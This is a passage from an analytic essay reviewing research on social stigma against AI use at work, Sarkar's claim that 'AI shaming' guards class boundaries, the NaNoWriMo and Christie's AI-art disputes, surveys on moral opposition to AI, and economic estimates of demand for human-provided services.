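If colleagues punish AI use, workers have an obvious reason to hide it, but Niszczota and Grützner found that denying it can backfire. People destroyed more of the bonus when counters said they had not used the AI than when the record showed they had not, apparently because they suspected some counters of lying. Workers who truthfully say they didn't use AI may therefore be punished because others hide their use.

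In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professionals who used AI at work at least weekly. Some concealed it to avoid disapproval. A trainee solicitor didn't mention it to older colleagues because she thought they would tell her to look things up in books. Others took pride in removing the signs of AI from their work. A lecturer checked his own writing for words such as "delves", using guidelines meant for catching students who use AI. Xia and colleagues interpret this partly as a way for people to confirm their own expertise, since spotting the AI's mistakes requires knowledge of the subject.

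One social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he said. He protected his standing by using AI rather than resisting it. He benefits from the belief that such work takes talent, and would lose his advantage if the colleague learned to do the same. People who hide their AI use can therefore have a selfish reason to let the stigma continue.

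Some people who don't mention using AI aren't hiding it. A professor of digital business said she doesn't talk about AI for the same reason she doesn't talk about using Google or Excel. The interviews, held in the winter of 2024–25, covered only 19 people, too few to show how common any of these motives is. Xia and colleagues also cite a study in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. This gap suggests a lot of concealment, though people may also overestimate how much others use AI.

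### Sarkar's argument about class

The experiments above concern one person's reputation. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, makes a larger claim about the rank of whole professions. Sarkar uses "AI shaming" for a range of behaviour, from criticising someone for using AI to insulting human work by comparing it with AI's, and argues that it defends the boundary around middle-class knowledge work. The argument has roughly five premises:

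| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People look down on others for using AI | Several experiments support it |
| AI lets people without a privileged education do professional work well | Partly tested |
| The people who do the shaming can manage without AI | Doubtful as a general rule |
| Their stated reasons, even if true, cover a deeper wish to protect their class | Untested |
| Shaming helps to keep outsiders out | Evidence of harm to some groups, but little on who enters a profession |

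Sarkar supports the second premise with research that found higher-paid occupations more exposed to AI than lower-paid ones, and with the economist David Autor's view that AI could let more workers take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. But Sarkar acknowledges that exposure measures where AI could be applied, not whether it will replace anyone. Autor's view is a prediction, so it doesn't establish that outsiders are already doing such work.

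Disapproving of AI use is not in itself a sign of class privilege. Sarkar overstates the case in writing that the arguments for shaming always come from people who can "pass" without AI. Almog's evaluators penalised AI use after relying on AI themselves, and a cross-section of the British public paid to punish it. Almog also found that people at different levels of education reduced their AI use by similar amounts when it was visible. These findings don't refute Sarkar, because a norm that began among professionals could have spread to everyone else.

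The fourth premise is central to the argument and the hardest to test. Sarkar accepts that complaints about job losses, poor quality and the use of copyrighted work may be true, and that people may be protecting their standing without knowing it. A professional's denial is therefore not evidence against the theory. Sarkar's main evidence is historical. Painters disparaged photography, and Henry VIII banned anyone below the rank of knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. These cases show that threatened groups sometimes present self-interest as taste or morality, but they don't show that today's critics of AI are doing so.

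There is stronger evidence that rules against AI can hurt outsiders. Sarkar cites a study in which software for detecting AI text wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5% of those by native speakers. In another study, people were more likely to suspect AI use when a freelancer's profile suggested an East Asian identity, and less likely to hire freelancers they suspected of using it. But a university could adopt a faulty detector because it wants to stop cheating, so we can't infer the motive from the harm.

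A direct test would vary who used the AI. Suppose copywriters and people in other jobs rate advertising copy. They read that its author was either a trained copywriter or a shop assistant, that the author did or did not use AI, and that the copywriter and the assistant write equally well without it. The table shows how many points the ratings might fall when people read that the author used AI.

| Judges | Trained copywriter used AI | Shop assistant used AI | Extra penalty for the outsider |
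|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| People in other jobs | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If judges cared only about effort, they would penalise both authors equally. The extra 0.2 from people in other jobs could be ordinary snobbery towards shop assistants. The remaining 0.6 would be evidence that copywriters were protecting their profession's standing. If the two groups of judges gave the same extra penalty, Sarkar's account would be much less convincing.

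Sarkar has an interest in the matter too, as an employee of Microsoft, which sells AI tools to these professionals. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Sarkar warns that people could misuse the charge of classism to dismiss real objections to AI.

### The National Novel Writing Month dispute

A few months before Sarkar's paper appeared, a writers' charity made a similar charge. National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), which challenged people to write 50,000 words of a novel each November, declared at the end of August 2024 that "the categorical condemnation of Artificial Intelligence has classist and ableist undertones", according to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is 'Classist and Ableist'*. A year earlier it had said only that people were welcome to use AI, though getting ChatGPT to write the whole novel would defeat the purpose.

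Matesic reproduces the charity's reasons in *This NaNoWriMo AI Controversy Is Shaking the Book World*. Some writers can't afford to pay a person for feedback, so AI is a practical choice for them. Others need help because they have a disability or are writing in a second language. Members of minorities get fewer publishing contracts, so more of them have to pay to publish their own books. After complaints, the charity added that some people in AI were harming writers, and that the technology was too broad to endorse or reject as a whole.

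Several members of its writers' board resigned. One was the novelist Cass Morris, whose reply appears in Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024). Morris's main objection was that AI companies had trained their systems on authors' books, including Morris's own, without consent or payment. Morris also argued that:

- writers can get free feedback from critique groups and fan-fiction communities
- disabled friends were furious that the charity had used them to defend AI
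- people become better writers by practising, which AI lets them skip
- AI doesn't remove the barriers that marginalised writers face in publishing.

The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war against generative AI* reports that Daniel José Older, another novelist who resigned, accused the charity of using the language of justice to shield its business interests. He pointed out that one of the charity's sponsors sold a generative AI product.

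The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The charity's point about money concerns the effect of condemning AI. If AI feedback is useful and poorer writers have no good substitute, a ban would hurt them most, whatever its supporters intended. Morris's point about free critique groups is only a partial answer, because a group takes time and someone working two jobs may have little. Matesic adds that many AI tools charge a fee. None of this shows whether the critics wanted to keep poorer writers out.

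Morris's own record is some evidence against that motive. Morris had taught newcomers for years through the challenge, which was free to enter, running workshops for high-school students and library visitors, and the reply recommends free ways to learn. Someone who wanted fewer competitors would be unlikely to do this. However, Morris rejected the charity's comparison of AI users to romance and fan fiction writers because those writers "work at their craft". This does limit who counts as a writer, but by effort rather than money or education.

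The complaint about training data also concerns property and income, and it would apply equally if only established novelists used AI. It could be sincere, self-interested and correct at the same time.

Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the charity closed the following spring. The charity had faced other scandals, so its closure is weak evidence of how many writers agreed with Morris.

### Resistance from people with little rank to lose

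Low-paid workers have resisted machines for at least two centuries. In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. In 2018, hotel workers in Las Vegas threatened to strike and won retraining and advance notice of new technology. Losing wages is enough to explain what both groups did, and neither was defending a privileged class.

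Sarkar could reply that knowledge workers are different because AI threatens their rank as well as their pay. That may be true, but a test would have to remove the threat to pay to isolate the threat to rank. A researcher could offer hotel cleaners and copywriters the same choice between two ways of introducing AI. Both would guarantee their salaries for life, but only one would let untrained people do the job with AI. If both groups believed the work would be equally good either way, but the copywriters gave up more money to keep untrained people out, that would be evidence that the copywriters were defending their rank.

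## Telling moral objection from the defence of status

Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to give people's work to AI would dislike both offers in that experiment, because trained staff would use the AI either way. They might pay nothing to keep untrained people out, just like someone with no objection to AI. The experiment can therefore reveal a defence of rank but not a moral conviction. Four further questions help to distinguish these motives from each other and from ordinary worries about results.

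| Question for the objector | Practical worry | Moral conviction | Status-guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you still object if the harms you cite were gone? | No | Yes | Often yes |
| Do you object as much when AI takes over other people's jobs, including low-status ones? | Yes, if the harm is as great | Yes, if the same principle applies | No |
| Do you avoid AI in private, even when that costs you something? | Only while you expect bad results | Yes | Less than in public |
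| Is there a remedy that would satisfy you? | Yes, better results | Yes, unless the principle rules out every remedy | Only one that protects your rank |

### Objections that outlast the harm

Psychologists developed the question about harm in research on genetically modified food. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reported that 64% of a representative American sample opposed such food, and that 71% of these opponents agreed it should be prohibited no matter the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin) later found the same attitude among 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany.

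*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Inbar and others, applies the idea to AI. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found as much moral language about AI as about genetically modified food and vaccines. They also found that moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The team's surveys are better evidence of what readers believe, because headlines only show how journalists write.

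In those surveys, representative samples of Americans were asked about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also thought that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong regardless of local customs. If "most" means more than half, then by this measure at least 22% of the sample objected morally to the least popular use, and at least 3% to the most popular.

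The obvious weakness is that people may not accept the premise. Someone sure that modified food causes disease may still think of disease when asked about harmless modified food. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Gray and Schein argued that this had happened in the American survey. Among the supposed absolutists, perceived risk accounted for 30 times more of the variation in moral judgements than disgust did. They called the respondents' position "empty absolutism" because it appeared only in answers to a hypothetical question.

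In *Reply to Gray & Schein (2016)*, Inbar et al. objected that the critics had treated all opposition as moral, and instead compared absolutists with other opponents. The odds of being an absolutist were about 1.7 times as high with each standard deviation increase in disgust, and about 1.35 times as high with each standard deviation increase in perceived risk.

Both findings could be right. Suppose every absolutist is disgusted by modified food, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. Disgust would then explain who is an absolutist, and perceived danger would explain how strongly each absolutist objects. Neither finding shows what absolutists would think if they came to believe the food was safe. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, Royzman and colleagues defend the simpler view that opponents think modified food is unsafe and not very useful.

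People may also find a choice so repugnant that they reject the idea of choosing. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* discusses such cases as "taboo trade-offs". A parent who says "never" when asked the price at which they would sell a child has not considered every price. Similarly, someone who says "no matter the benefits" may be expressing disgust at the question rather than predicting what they would think if the benefits were real.

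Asking people whether something is immoral doesn't show why they object to it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, one of which is that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with that statement because they expect the weapons to kill civilians. The paper notes that to study this kind of opposition, a survey would have to vary expected performance, legality, civilian harm or strategic consequences. A survey about AI art could likewise vary whether the artists had consented, whether illustrators would keep their incomes and how good the pictures were. Changing one at a time would show which matter to people.

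Even a perfect version of this test is poor at detecting status-guarding, because people guarding their status may also keep objecting however much the machine improves. Suppose half of a group of objectors have a moral conviction and half are guarding their status, and that 90% of the first half and 70% of the second say they would still object. The probability that someone who gives this answer has a moral conviction is then 90 ÷ (90 + 70) = 56%, up from 50% before the test.

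### Other people's jobs

Friis and Riley's survey is useful here because nearly all the ratings concerned somebody else's work. Respondents supported automating about 30% of the 940 occupations, and 58% when they rated the same jobs again imagining better and cheaper AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* quotes their conclusion that most resistance depends on what people think AI can do.

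The percentages alone don't establish that better and cheaper AI overcame "most" of the resistance. Out of every 100 occupations, 70 lacked support for automation at first, and better and cheaper AI won support for 28 of those, or only 40%. Resistance may also have weakened in the other 42 without disappearing, which a count of occupations would miss.

Respondents felt strong moral repugnance at automating a smaller group of jobs, about 12% of all occupations, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard Business School article. These include clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Respondents were also unwilling to automate the work of nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers, but the article describes this as ambivalence rather than repugnance. They may have doubted that AI would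 be better, or disliked the thought of people losing their jobs.

Respondents found it morally acceptable to replace transport planners, clerks and data-entry workers, but not childcare workers. If they were defending prestigious work, they should have protected transport planners, who usually have a degree, before childcare workers, who are among the worst paid in the United States. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as features the protected jobs share. People also resist automating the work of fraud examiners, although AI could do it, perhaps because an examiner's mistake could ruin an innocent person.

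Care and moral responsibility therefore fit these examples better than prestige does, though they don't fit all of them. Nobody depends on a sprinter for care, and people probably want human sprinters because a race between machines would defeat the purpose. The same may be true of artists. A dozen examples are also too few to rule out some influence of prestige, since clergy and therapists have a fair amount of it. A better check would score all 940 occupations for prestige and care, then test whether repugnance still rises with prestige among jobs that involve equal amounts of care.

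Respondents were much happier for AI to help people than to replace them. SUFE reports that 94% favoured using current AI to assist workers, and almost 96% favoured using a more advanced version to do so. So most people seem to care about who does the job, rather than whether AI is involved.

The survey can't identify individuals who guard their status, because it didn't ask people about automating their own occupations. A researcher could look for them by comparing nurses' opposition to automating nursing with other people's opposition to it. If the nurses objected more to automating nursing but no more than anyone else to automating other jobs, they might be protecting themselves, or they might know more about what can go wrong on a ward.

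A narrow objection can also be sincere. A priest may believe that only a person can hear confession but have no such belief about supermarket checkouts, so it would be unfair to call the priest a hypocrite for using a self-service till. A broad objection may be insincere, because an illustrator can say that cleaners should keep their jobs too without giving anything up. Riley makes a similar point about the survey, warning that people may become less comfortable with automation once it is happening.

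### What makes a use of AI acceptable

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reasons behind such judgements. In the study, 589 Americans each rated twelve uses of AI from a set of 100. They ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

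The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Judgements about consequences therefore explain much, but not all, of what people accept.

The ratings also provide another check on prestige. Robot surgery without a doctor present scored 1.90 and robot childcare scored 1.89, although surgeons have far more prestige than childcare workers. For personal uses of AI, such as robot childcare, Eriksson and colleagues' results give this formula:

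acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality's score is the share of people who ticked it. For robot childcare, 86% ticked "risky", 15% "beneficial", 11% "dishonest", 78% "unnatural" and 47% "reduces accountability". The formula gives a rating of 1.99, close to the actual one.

| Robot childcare | Predicted acceptability |
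|---|---|
| As people see it now | 1.99 |
| If nobody thought it risky | 2.89 |
| If nobody thought it risky and everybody thought it beneficial | 5.20 |

A rating of 4 is neutral. Removing the risk leaves robot childcare unacceptable, so the objection seems to persist without the harm. But adding a benefit that everyone recognises makes it acceptable, so the objection doesn't look absolute. This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that changing people's beliefs about one use would have the same effect as the existing differences between uses. Friis and Riley's respondents kept rejecting AI childcare even when it was supposed to be better and cheaper, perhaps because they didn't believe that a child could benefit from it.

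The 91.4% probably exaggerates how well the qualities explain people's judgements. The same people ticked the qualities and then rated the uses, so someone who hated a use may have ticked every bad quality. To correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot.

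None of the five qualities on the list described a threat to a person's rank. A portrait painter who resents competition from AI might tick "unnatural" because no other option fits that feeling better. So the study shows that moral vocabulary predicts what people accept, but it doesn't rule out that status influences which words they choose.

### In private and at a cost

In Eriksson and colleagues' study, people with more experience of AI found it more acceptable, though the correlation was only 0.22. Using AI may change people's minds, or people who already approve of it may use it more. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* addresses part of this problem by measuring attitudes first and behaviour later. The team invited earlier respondents back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a grading task in which they could use AI to their own advantage. Respondents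 who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less.

Refusing is better evidence of conviction than a survey answer, because people gave something up to do it. It doesn't prove that the conviction caused the refusal, since someone who had never found AI reliable might both condemn it in the survey and ignore it in the task. Professional status is an unlikely explanation, however, because few people in a representative sample grade work for a living.

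The surveys offer further evidence that people who object to AI are not just defending the status of their own occupation. People who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others, so a single underlying attitude explained the answers best. A painter who was only protecting painters would mind AI art much more than AI legal tools. But a general distrust of technology companies would produce the same pattern, and that distrust is not a distinctly moral objection.

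A sacrifice is convincing evidence of principle only if nobody else knows about it. A novelist who publicly turns down £5,000 from an AI company loses the money but may gain admiration from other writers, so the refusal could be a status signal. A novelist who turns it down and tells nobody might still just have a distaste for AI, since a taste learned from one's class can persist in private.

People can also fail this test without being insincere. An illustrator who wants the law to stop companies training AI on unlicensed pictures may use such an AI until the law changes. An illustrator who gave it up alone might lose £200 a week without affecting the companies. Someone who supports higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what they owe, and the illustrator can make the same defence. The defence fails if the illustrator says that each use of the AI is wrong in itself.

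### Whether a principle should bend to benefits

The psychologists found that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it, even though most opponents said that practical improvements wouldn't change their minds. An opponent might first object to the water that data centres use, then turn to AI's mistakes when someone disputes the figures, and finally say that struggle is the point of writing. Such shifts can make consequence insensitivity look like a failure to think, because the conclusion seems to have come before the reasons.

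That suspicion is sometimes correct, but people also choose reasons they expect a listener to share. A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong may talk about cholesterol to a friend who doesn't care about animals. The vegetarian may believe both arguments, and refuting the one about cholesterol doesn't refute the one about killing.

A principled objection should hold even when the thing objected to brings benefits. A judge who thinks it is wrong to take a bribe should also refuse a larger one. Ruskin wanted buyers to give up any savings that depended on degrading a worker, so telling him that the beads had become even cheaper would have missed his point. The finding that most opponents of AI wouldn't change their minds if it proved beneficial therefore doesn't show that they are irrational, since they may be objecting on principle.

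A principled objection can still rest on a bad principle. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, grants that an objection of this kind could be reasonable and then asks whether it is reasonable in the case of AI. The answer probably differs between objections. Most people accept that it is wrong to use someone's work without permission, at least in many circumstances. Far fewer accept that it is wrong for a machine to write a poem, so someone who believes that needs to explain why. Holding the belief firmly doesn't justify it, because people have condemned homosexuality just as firmly.

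Someone can hold a moral objection regardless of the benefits, but whether it applies still depends on the facts. A judge who refuses bribes on principle has no reason to refuse a salary. Similarly, an objection to training AI on pictures without the artists' consent doesn't apply to an AI trained only on pictures whose artists agreed. Someone who makes the same complaint about both has misunderstood the facts or has another objection.

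Asking objectors what remedy they would accept helps to tell a moral objection from a defence of status. Someone who objects that artists did not consent can say whose consent would be enough, and others can check whether it has been given. But some sincere objections allow no remedy except stopping, such as a priest's belief that no machine should hear confession. And someone guarding their status can propose a remedy that sounds fair but protects their rank, such as a rule that only qualified professionals may use AI. When a large group makes new demands after a remedy, that does not prove bad faith, because the members who wanted consent may have stopped objecting, leaving those who wanted something else.

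### The open letter to Christie's

In February 2025 the auction house Christie's announced *Augmented Intelligence*, the first sale at a major auction house devoted entirely to AI art. An open letter, *Cancel the Christie's AI Art Auction* (2025), appeared online the next day. The signatories asked Christie's to cancel the sale because many of the works, they argued, came from AI models trained on copyrighted art without a licence. They also argued that the companies behind these models were exploiting artists by using their work "without permission or payment" to build products that competed with them.

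Porterfield (2025), in *Thousands call on Christie's to cancel AI art auction in open letter*, counted 3,576 signatures after two days, and the total eventually reached 6,566. Near the top of the list, most signatories who gave an occupation were illustrators, concept artists and other creative workers, many of them freelance. Later names include art students, an architect and an Orthodox deacon. So most of the visible signatories had an income or a future career to protect, but few were probably competing for space at Christie's.

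Nobody asked the signatories the four questions, so the letter and their public statements have to serve instead.

The letter mainly objected to the use of artists' work without permission or payment. Taken literally, that objection would not apply to AI art made with licensed data. But the letter also complained that AI products compete with artists, which would still be true if every artist had licensed their work.

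The letter mentioned only artists, but that is weak evidence of selfishness, since there was no reason to discuss other people's jobs, such as those in call centres, in a letter to an auction house about an art sale.

Signing was public and free, so it would be more informative to know how many signatories had turned down paid work that involved AI, and whether they had told anyone.

The letter called for the sale to be cancelled, which was the wrong remedy for part of what it complained about. Charles Csuri made one of the works in 1966 with a mathematical function. Harold Cohen made another in 1987 with a drawing program he had developed himself. Refik Anadol's video, the most expensive lot, used satellite images of Earth and 1.2 million images from the International Space Station. As described in the sale coverage, none of these three works depended on illustrators' pictures, and together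 they brought in 47% of the money.

Withdrawing only the works made with unlicensed models would have met the complaint about consent, but the signatories asked for the whole auction to be cancelled. They may have objected to AI art as such. They may equally not have studied the catalogue, or have found "cancel the auction" easier to organise around than a list of lots. One signatory, Ed Newton-Rex, runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for sourcing data more fairly. Certification would be pointless to someone who wanted no AI art at all, so he at least seems to have wanted a narrower remedy.

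The artist Karla Ortiz told Michigan Public (2025) that Christie's was a household name and that the show "basically normalizes what I consider theft". Her objection is about status, because she didn't want Christie's to lend its prestige to AI art. But she wasn't necessarily trying to protect the status of painters, just as someone can oppose giving a plagiarist a literary prize without hoping to win it.

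Christie's replied that the artists in the sale had established practices and were using AI to enhance their work. That may answer people who thought AI art took no skill, but it doesn't answer a complaint about consent. Sarp Kerem Yavuz, an artist with work in the sale, addressed that complaint more directly, saying that most AI images combine millions of others, so no single artist can claim that an image of a meadow or a knight came from their work. This is a good reason to think each artist contributes very little to a given image. But it doesn't show that the companies needed no permission, since a penny taken from each of a million people still adds up to £10,000.

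Christie's went ahead with the auction, and 28 of the 34 lots sold, according to Brady (2025), *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*. The headline compares a total that includes buyers' fees with an estimate that doesn't. The third column below removes a 26% fee from each price, which leaves a round bid in every case.

| | Price with fees | Price without fees | Estimate without fees |
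|---|---|---|---|
| Anadol, *ISS Dreams* | $277,200 | $220,000 | $150,000–200,000 |
| Herndon and Dryhurst, *Embedding Study 1 & 2* | $94,500 | $75,000 | $70,000–90,000 |
| Csuri, *Bspline Men* | $50,400 | $40,000 | $55,000–65,000 |
| Cohen, *Untitled* | $11,340 | $9,000 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Whole sale | $728,784 | $578,400 | $600,000 or more |

On a like-for-like basis, the sale fell slightly short of its low estimate, and Anadol's video accounted for 38% of it. The lot with the highest estimate, by Pindar Van Arman, didn't sell. The letter may have put off some buyers or attracted others through publicity. Brady notes that 37% of registered bidders were new to Christie's, but there was no similar sale without a letter for comparison. The total doesn't show whether the signatories were right, because goods obtained wrongly can also sell well.

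### Mixed motives

An illustrator could easily have signed for several reasons, such as anger about consent, fear of losing work and dislike of seeing AI art in a famous auction house. Testing for one motive at a time can then be misleading. Suppose the illustrator objects to AI art both because artists haven't consented and because it lowers illustrators' status, and either reason would be enough. Removing one reason would leave the objection in place, so someone testing for that reason could wrongly conclude that it played no part.

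| | Artists haven't consented | Artists have consented |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers illustrators' rank | Objects | Objects |
| Illustrators' rank is safe | Objects | Doesn't object |

Suppose an illustrator objects when the artists have not consented and the illustrator's own rank is threatened. A critic who secures the artists' consent will see that the illustrator still objects, and may conclude that the talk of consent was a cover for status. A defender who instead makes the illustrator's rank safe will also see no change, and may conclude that status had nothing to do with it. Both would be wrong, because either concern alone is enough to sustain the objection. To discover this, they would have to change the two conditions separately and together.

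This matters for accusations like Sarkar's that AI shaming defends a class boundary, whatever reasons people give for it. People who keep objecting after their stated reason has been addressed may have a hidden status motive, but their persistence doesn't show that the stated reason was insincere.

Proof of a status motive would not refute the objection either. If an illustrator complains that an AI company trained its model on their pictures without permission, the illustrator's motive has no bearing on whether the company did so. Philosophers call it a genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. Both sides of the dispute over the Christie's sale had interests. The signatories had careers to protect, Yavuz had a work in the sale and Christie's stood to collect about $150,000 in buyers' fees. If an interest were enough to refute a conclusion, it would be false both that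 Christie's should have cancelled the sale and that it was entitled to go ahead.

Motives matter when other people have to take someone's word for something. An illustrator's claim that customers will never accept AI pictures rests partly on the illustrator's judgement, which fear or pride may distort. The designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study overestimated what their own games would sell for, which shows that such judgements can be badly wrong even without a proven status motive. It is therefore sensible to look for sales data, because once they are available, the illustrator's motive no longer matters in judging whether the claim is true.

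Knowing people's motives also helps predict what would end a dispute. Licensing deals should satisfy most of the signatories if they mainly wanted consent and payment. But if their main aim was to protect illustrators' standing, AI companies could license every picture they use and still face a similar letter before the next sale.

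## Estimating how much human work the premium could support

Whatever motivated the people who signed the Christie's letter, their future incomes depend on how many customers will keep paying for human work. A premium supports a job only if it covers the cost of the worker's time. Suppose a machine can diagnose a rash, and a doctor who earns £60 an hour could spend fifteen minutes explaining the diagnosis. The clinic would lose money on the explanation unless patients would pay at least £15 for it. A £3 premium on a haiku mug may support a poet who sells thousands of mugs, but it supports very few poets because each one serves thousands of customers.

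On 14 April 2026 Imas argued in *What will be scarce?* that a great deal of human work would survive even if machines could produce everything that people produce now. The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes ordinary goods and services cheaper to produce, so their prices fall.
2. People can buy what they bought before and have money left over, which means that their real incomes have risen.
3. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on things whose value depends on a human provider.
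4. Machines can't take over this spending, because removing the human would remove part of what people are paying for. Jobs therefore move to the relational sector.

The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things and workers moved to the industries that made them. It is doubtful that people would spend the savings from automation on things made by humans. They could buy more machine-made goods instead, which wouldn't create any work for humans.

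### A household with £35 to spare

A household might spend £70 of every £100 on automated goods and £30 on human services. If automated goods halve in price, the same goods cost £35, which leaves £35 to spare. Spending on human services rises by £21, to £51, if the household puts 60% of the spare money into them, but by only £7, to £37, if it puts in 20%.

Spending on human services rises in both cases. It falls only if the household spends more on automated goods after they get cheaper than it did before. For example, if their price halved and the household bought 2.4 times as many, it would spend £84 on them and have £16 left for human services.

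Economists would describe the difference between 60% and 20% as a difference in income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when a household's total spending rises by 1%. The old basket now costs £65, so the household's £100 goes 54% further. If the household doesn't replace human services with goods just because the goods got cheaper, then

spending on human services = £30 × (100 ÷ 65)^elasticity

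The 60% case requires an elasticity of about 1.23, and the 20% case about 0.49.

### Past shifts between sectors

Imas relies on an estimate that income effects explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors. An income effect is a change in what people buy because they are richer, while a price effect is a change caused by relative prices. The estimate comes from the 2019 revision of *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015), which studies agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War.

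In the next version, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) put the figure at 73%. This is a share of the employment shifts within countries that their model predicts, and the model accounts for 57% of the variation in service employment relative to manufacturing. They also note that Timo Boppart, using a different model and American data, found that income and prices mattered about equally.

Their elasticities are more useful for the household example. For the average American household, they estimate 0.37 for agricultural products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. An elasticity of 1.20 would raise the household's spending on human services to about £50. The 60% case therefore in effect assumes that people will want human services about as much as they have wanted services in general. The elasticity may be lower in rich countries, where services already take up most of the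 budget. Using country-level data, Comin and colleagues calculate 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 but 1.04 for the Netherlands. The Dutch figure would raise the household's spending to £47.

However, "services" also include insurance and phone contracts, and few people care whether a human provides those. Comin and colleagues found that elasticities vary a lot within services, so the elasticity for human-provided services could be well above or below 1.20.

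### What richer households buy

In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth. Imas reports that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2018) traced the wages paid along each product's whole supply chain and found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services.

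These patterns fit the argument, but labour-intensive work isn't necessarily relational. Wages may make up most of the price of a parcel delivery even though the customer would be just as happy with a robot. Similarly, rich parents in 2022 may have hired human tutors because no machine could teach as well. Their spending shows they wanted good teaching, which they might now buy from an AI.

Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which cut staff and mechanised more of its coffee-making, then concluded that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

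The example shows that a large firm with thin profit margins can find it worthwhile to employ more people than it needs to make coffee. But Starbucks changed several things at once, and some of them, such as comfortable chairs, had nothing to do with staffing. More baristas may also have shortened the queues. To isolate the value of human contact, the company would have to add staff to a random selection of shops, change nothing else, and check whether the extra sales covered their wages.

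### Labour's share of income

Imas says that labour's total share of income may well shrink, but that demand for relational work will keep it well above zero. He limits the argument mainly to rich countries. Poorer countries that make commodities for export may lose that work before their own consumers can afford many human services.

The household example shows how human services can boom while labour's share falls. We assume that the household represents the whole economy and that wages made up half the price of the automated goods before machines replaced the workers. Removing those wages halved the price. We also assume that wages always make up 80% of the price of human services.

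| | Before | After, if 60% goes to human services | After, if 20% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on automated goods | £70 | £49 | £63 |
| Spending on human services | £30 | £51 | £37 |
| Wages in automated industries | £35 | £0 | £0 |
| Wages in human services | £24 | £41 | £30 |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 41% | 30% |

Even if the household spent the whole £35 on human services, labour's share would fall to 52%. Hubmer found similar opposing effects in American data. Until the early 1980s, rising incomes shifted enough spending to labour-intensive goods to offset the replacement of workers by machines. Then equipment prices began to fall faster and labour's share declined, although richer households still favoured labour-intensive goods.

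### When the household's own wages fall

In this example, the £35 that buyers save is what workers in the automated industries used to earn. A household that depended on those wages would not have £100 to spend.

| Household's income | Spare money after buying the old basket | Human services, 60% rule | Human services, 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £35 | £51 | £37 |
| £80 | £15 | £39 | £33 |
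| £65 | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| £50 | −£15 | £21 | £27 |

At £65 the household can just afford what it bought before. Below that it has to cut back, and a household that would have spent most of a windfall on human services also makes most of its cuts there.

If the owners of the machines receive the lost wages, they could in principle spend them on human services instead. Suppose that, of ten such households, nine fall to £50 each and the tenth, which owns the machines, rises to £550. If all ten follow the 60% rule, they spend £510 on human services, as much as if each had kept £100, but £321 of that comes from the owner. If the owner puts only 20% of its spare money into human services, the total falls to £316, barely more than the £300 that the ten spent before automation.

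A rich household might well invest its money instead of spending it on other people's services, because it has limited time to enjoy them. In a conversation with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. If machines can build the next data centre, reinvesting that wealth creates hardly any work for people.

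Concentrated wealth would also change what the work is like. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times warns that many people could be competing to please a small elite, which is much less appealing than everyone shopping at each other's craft markets.

### When the household stops caring who provides the service

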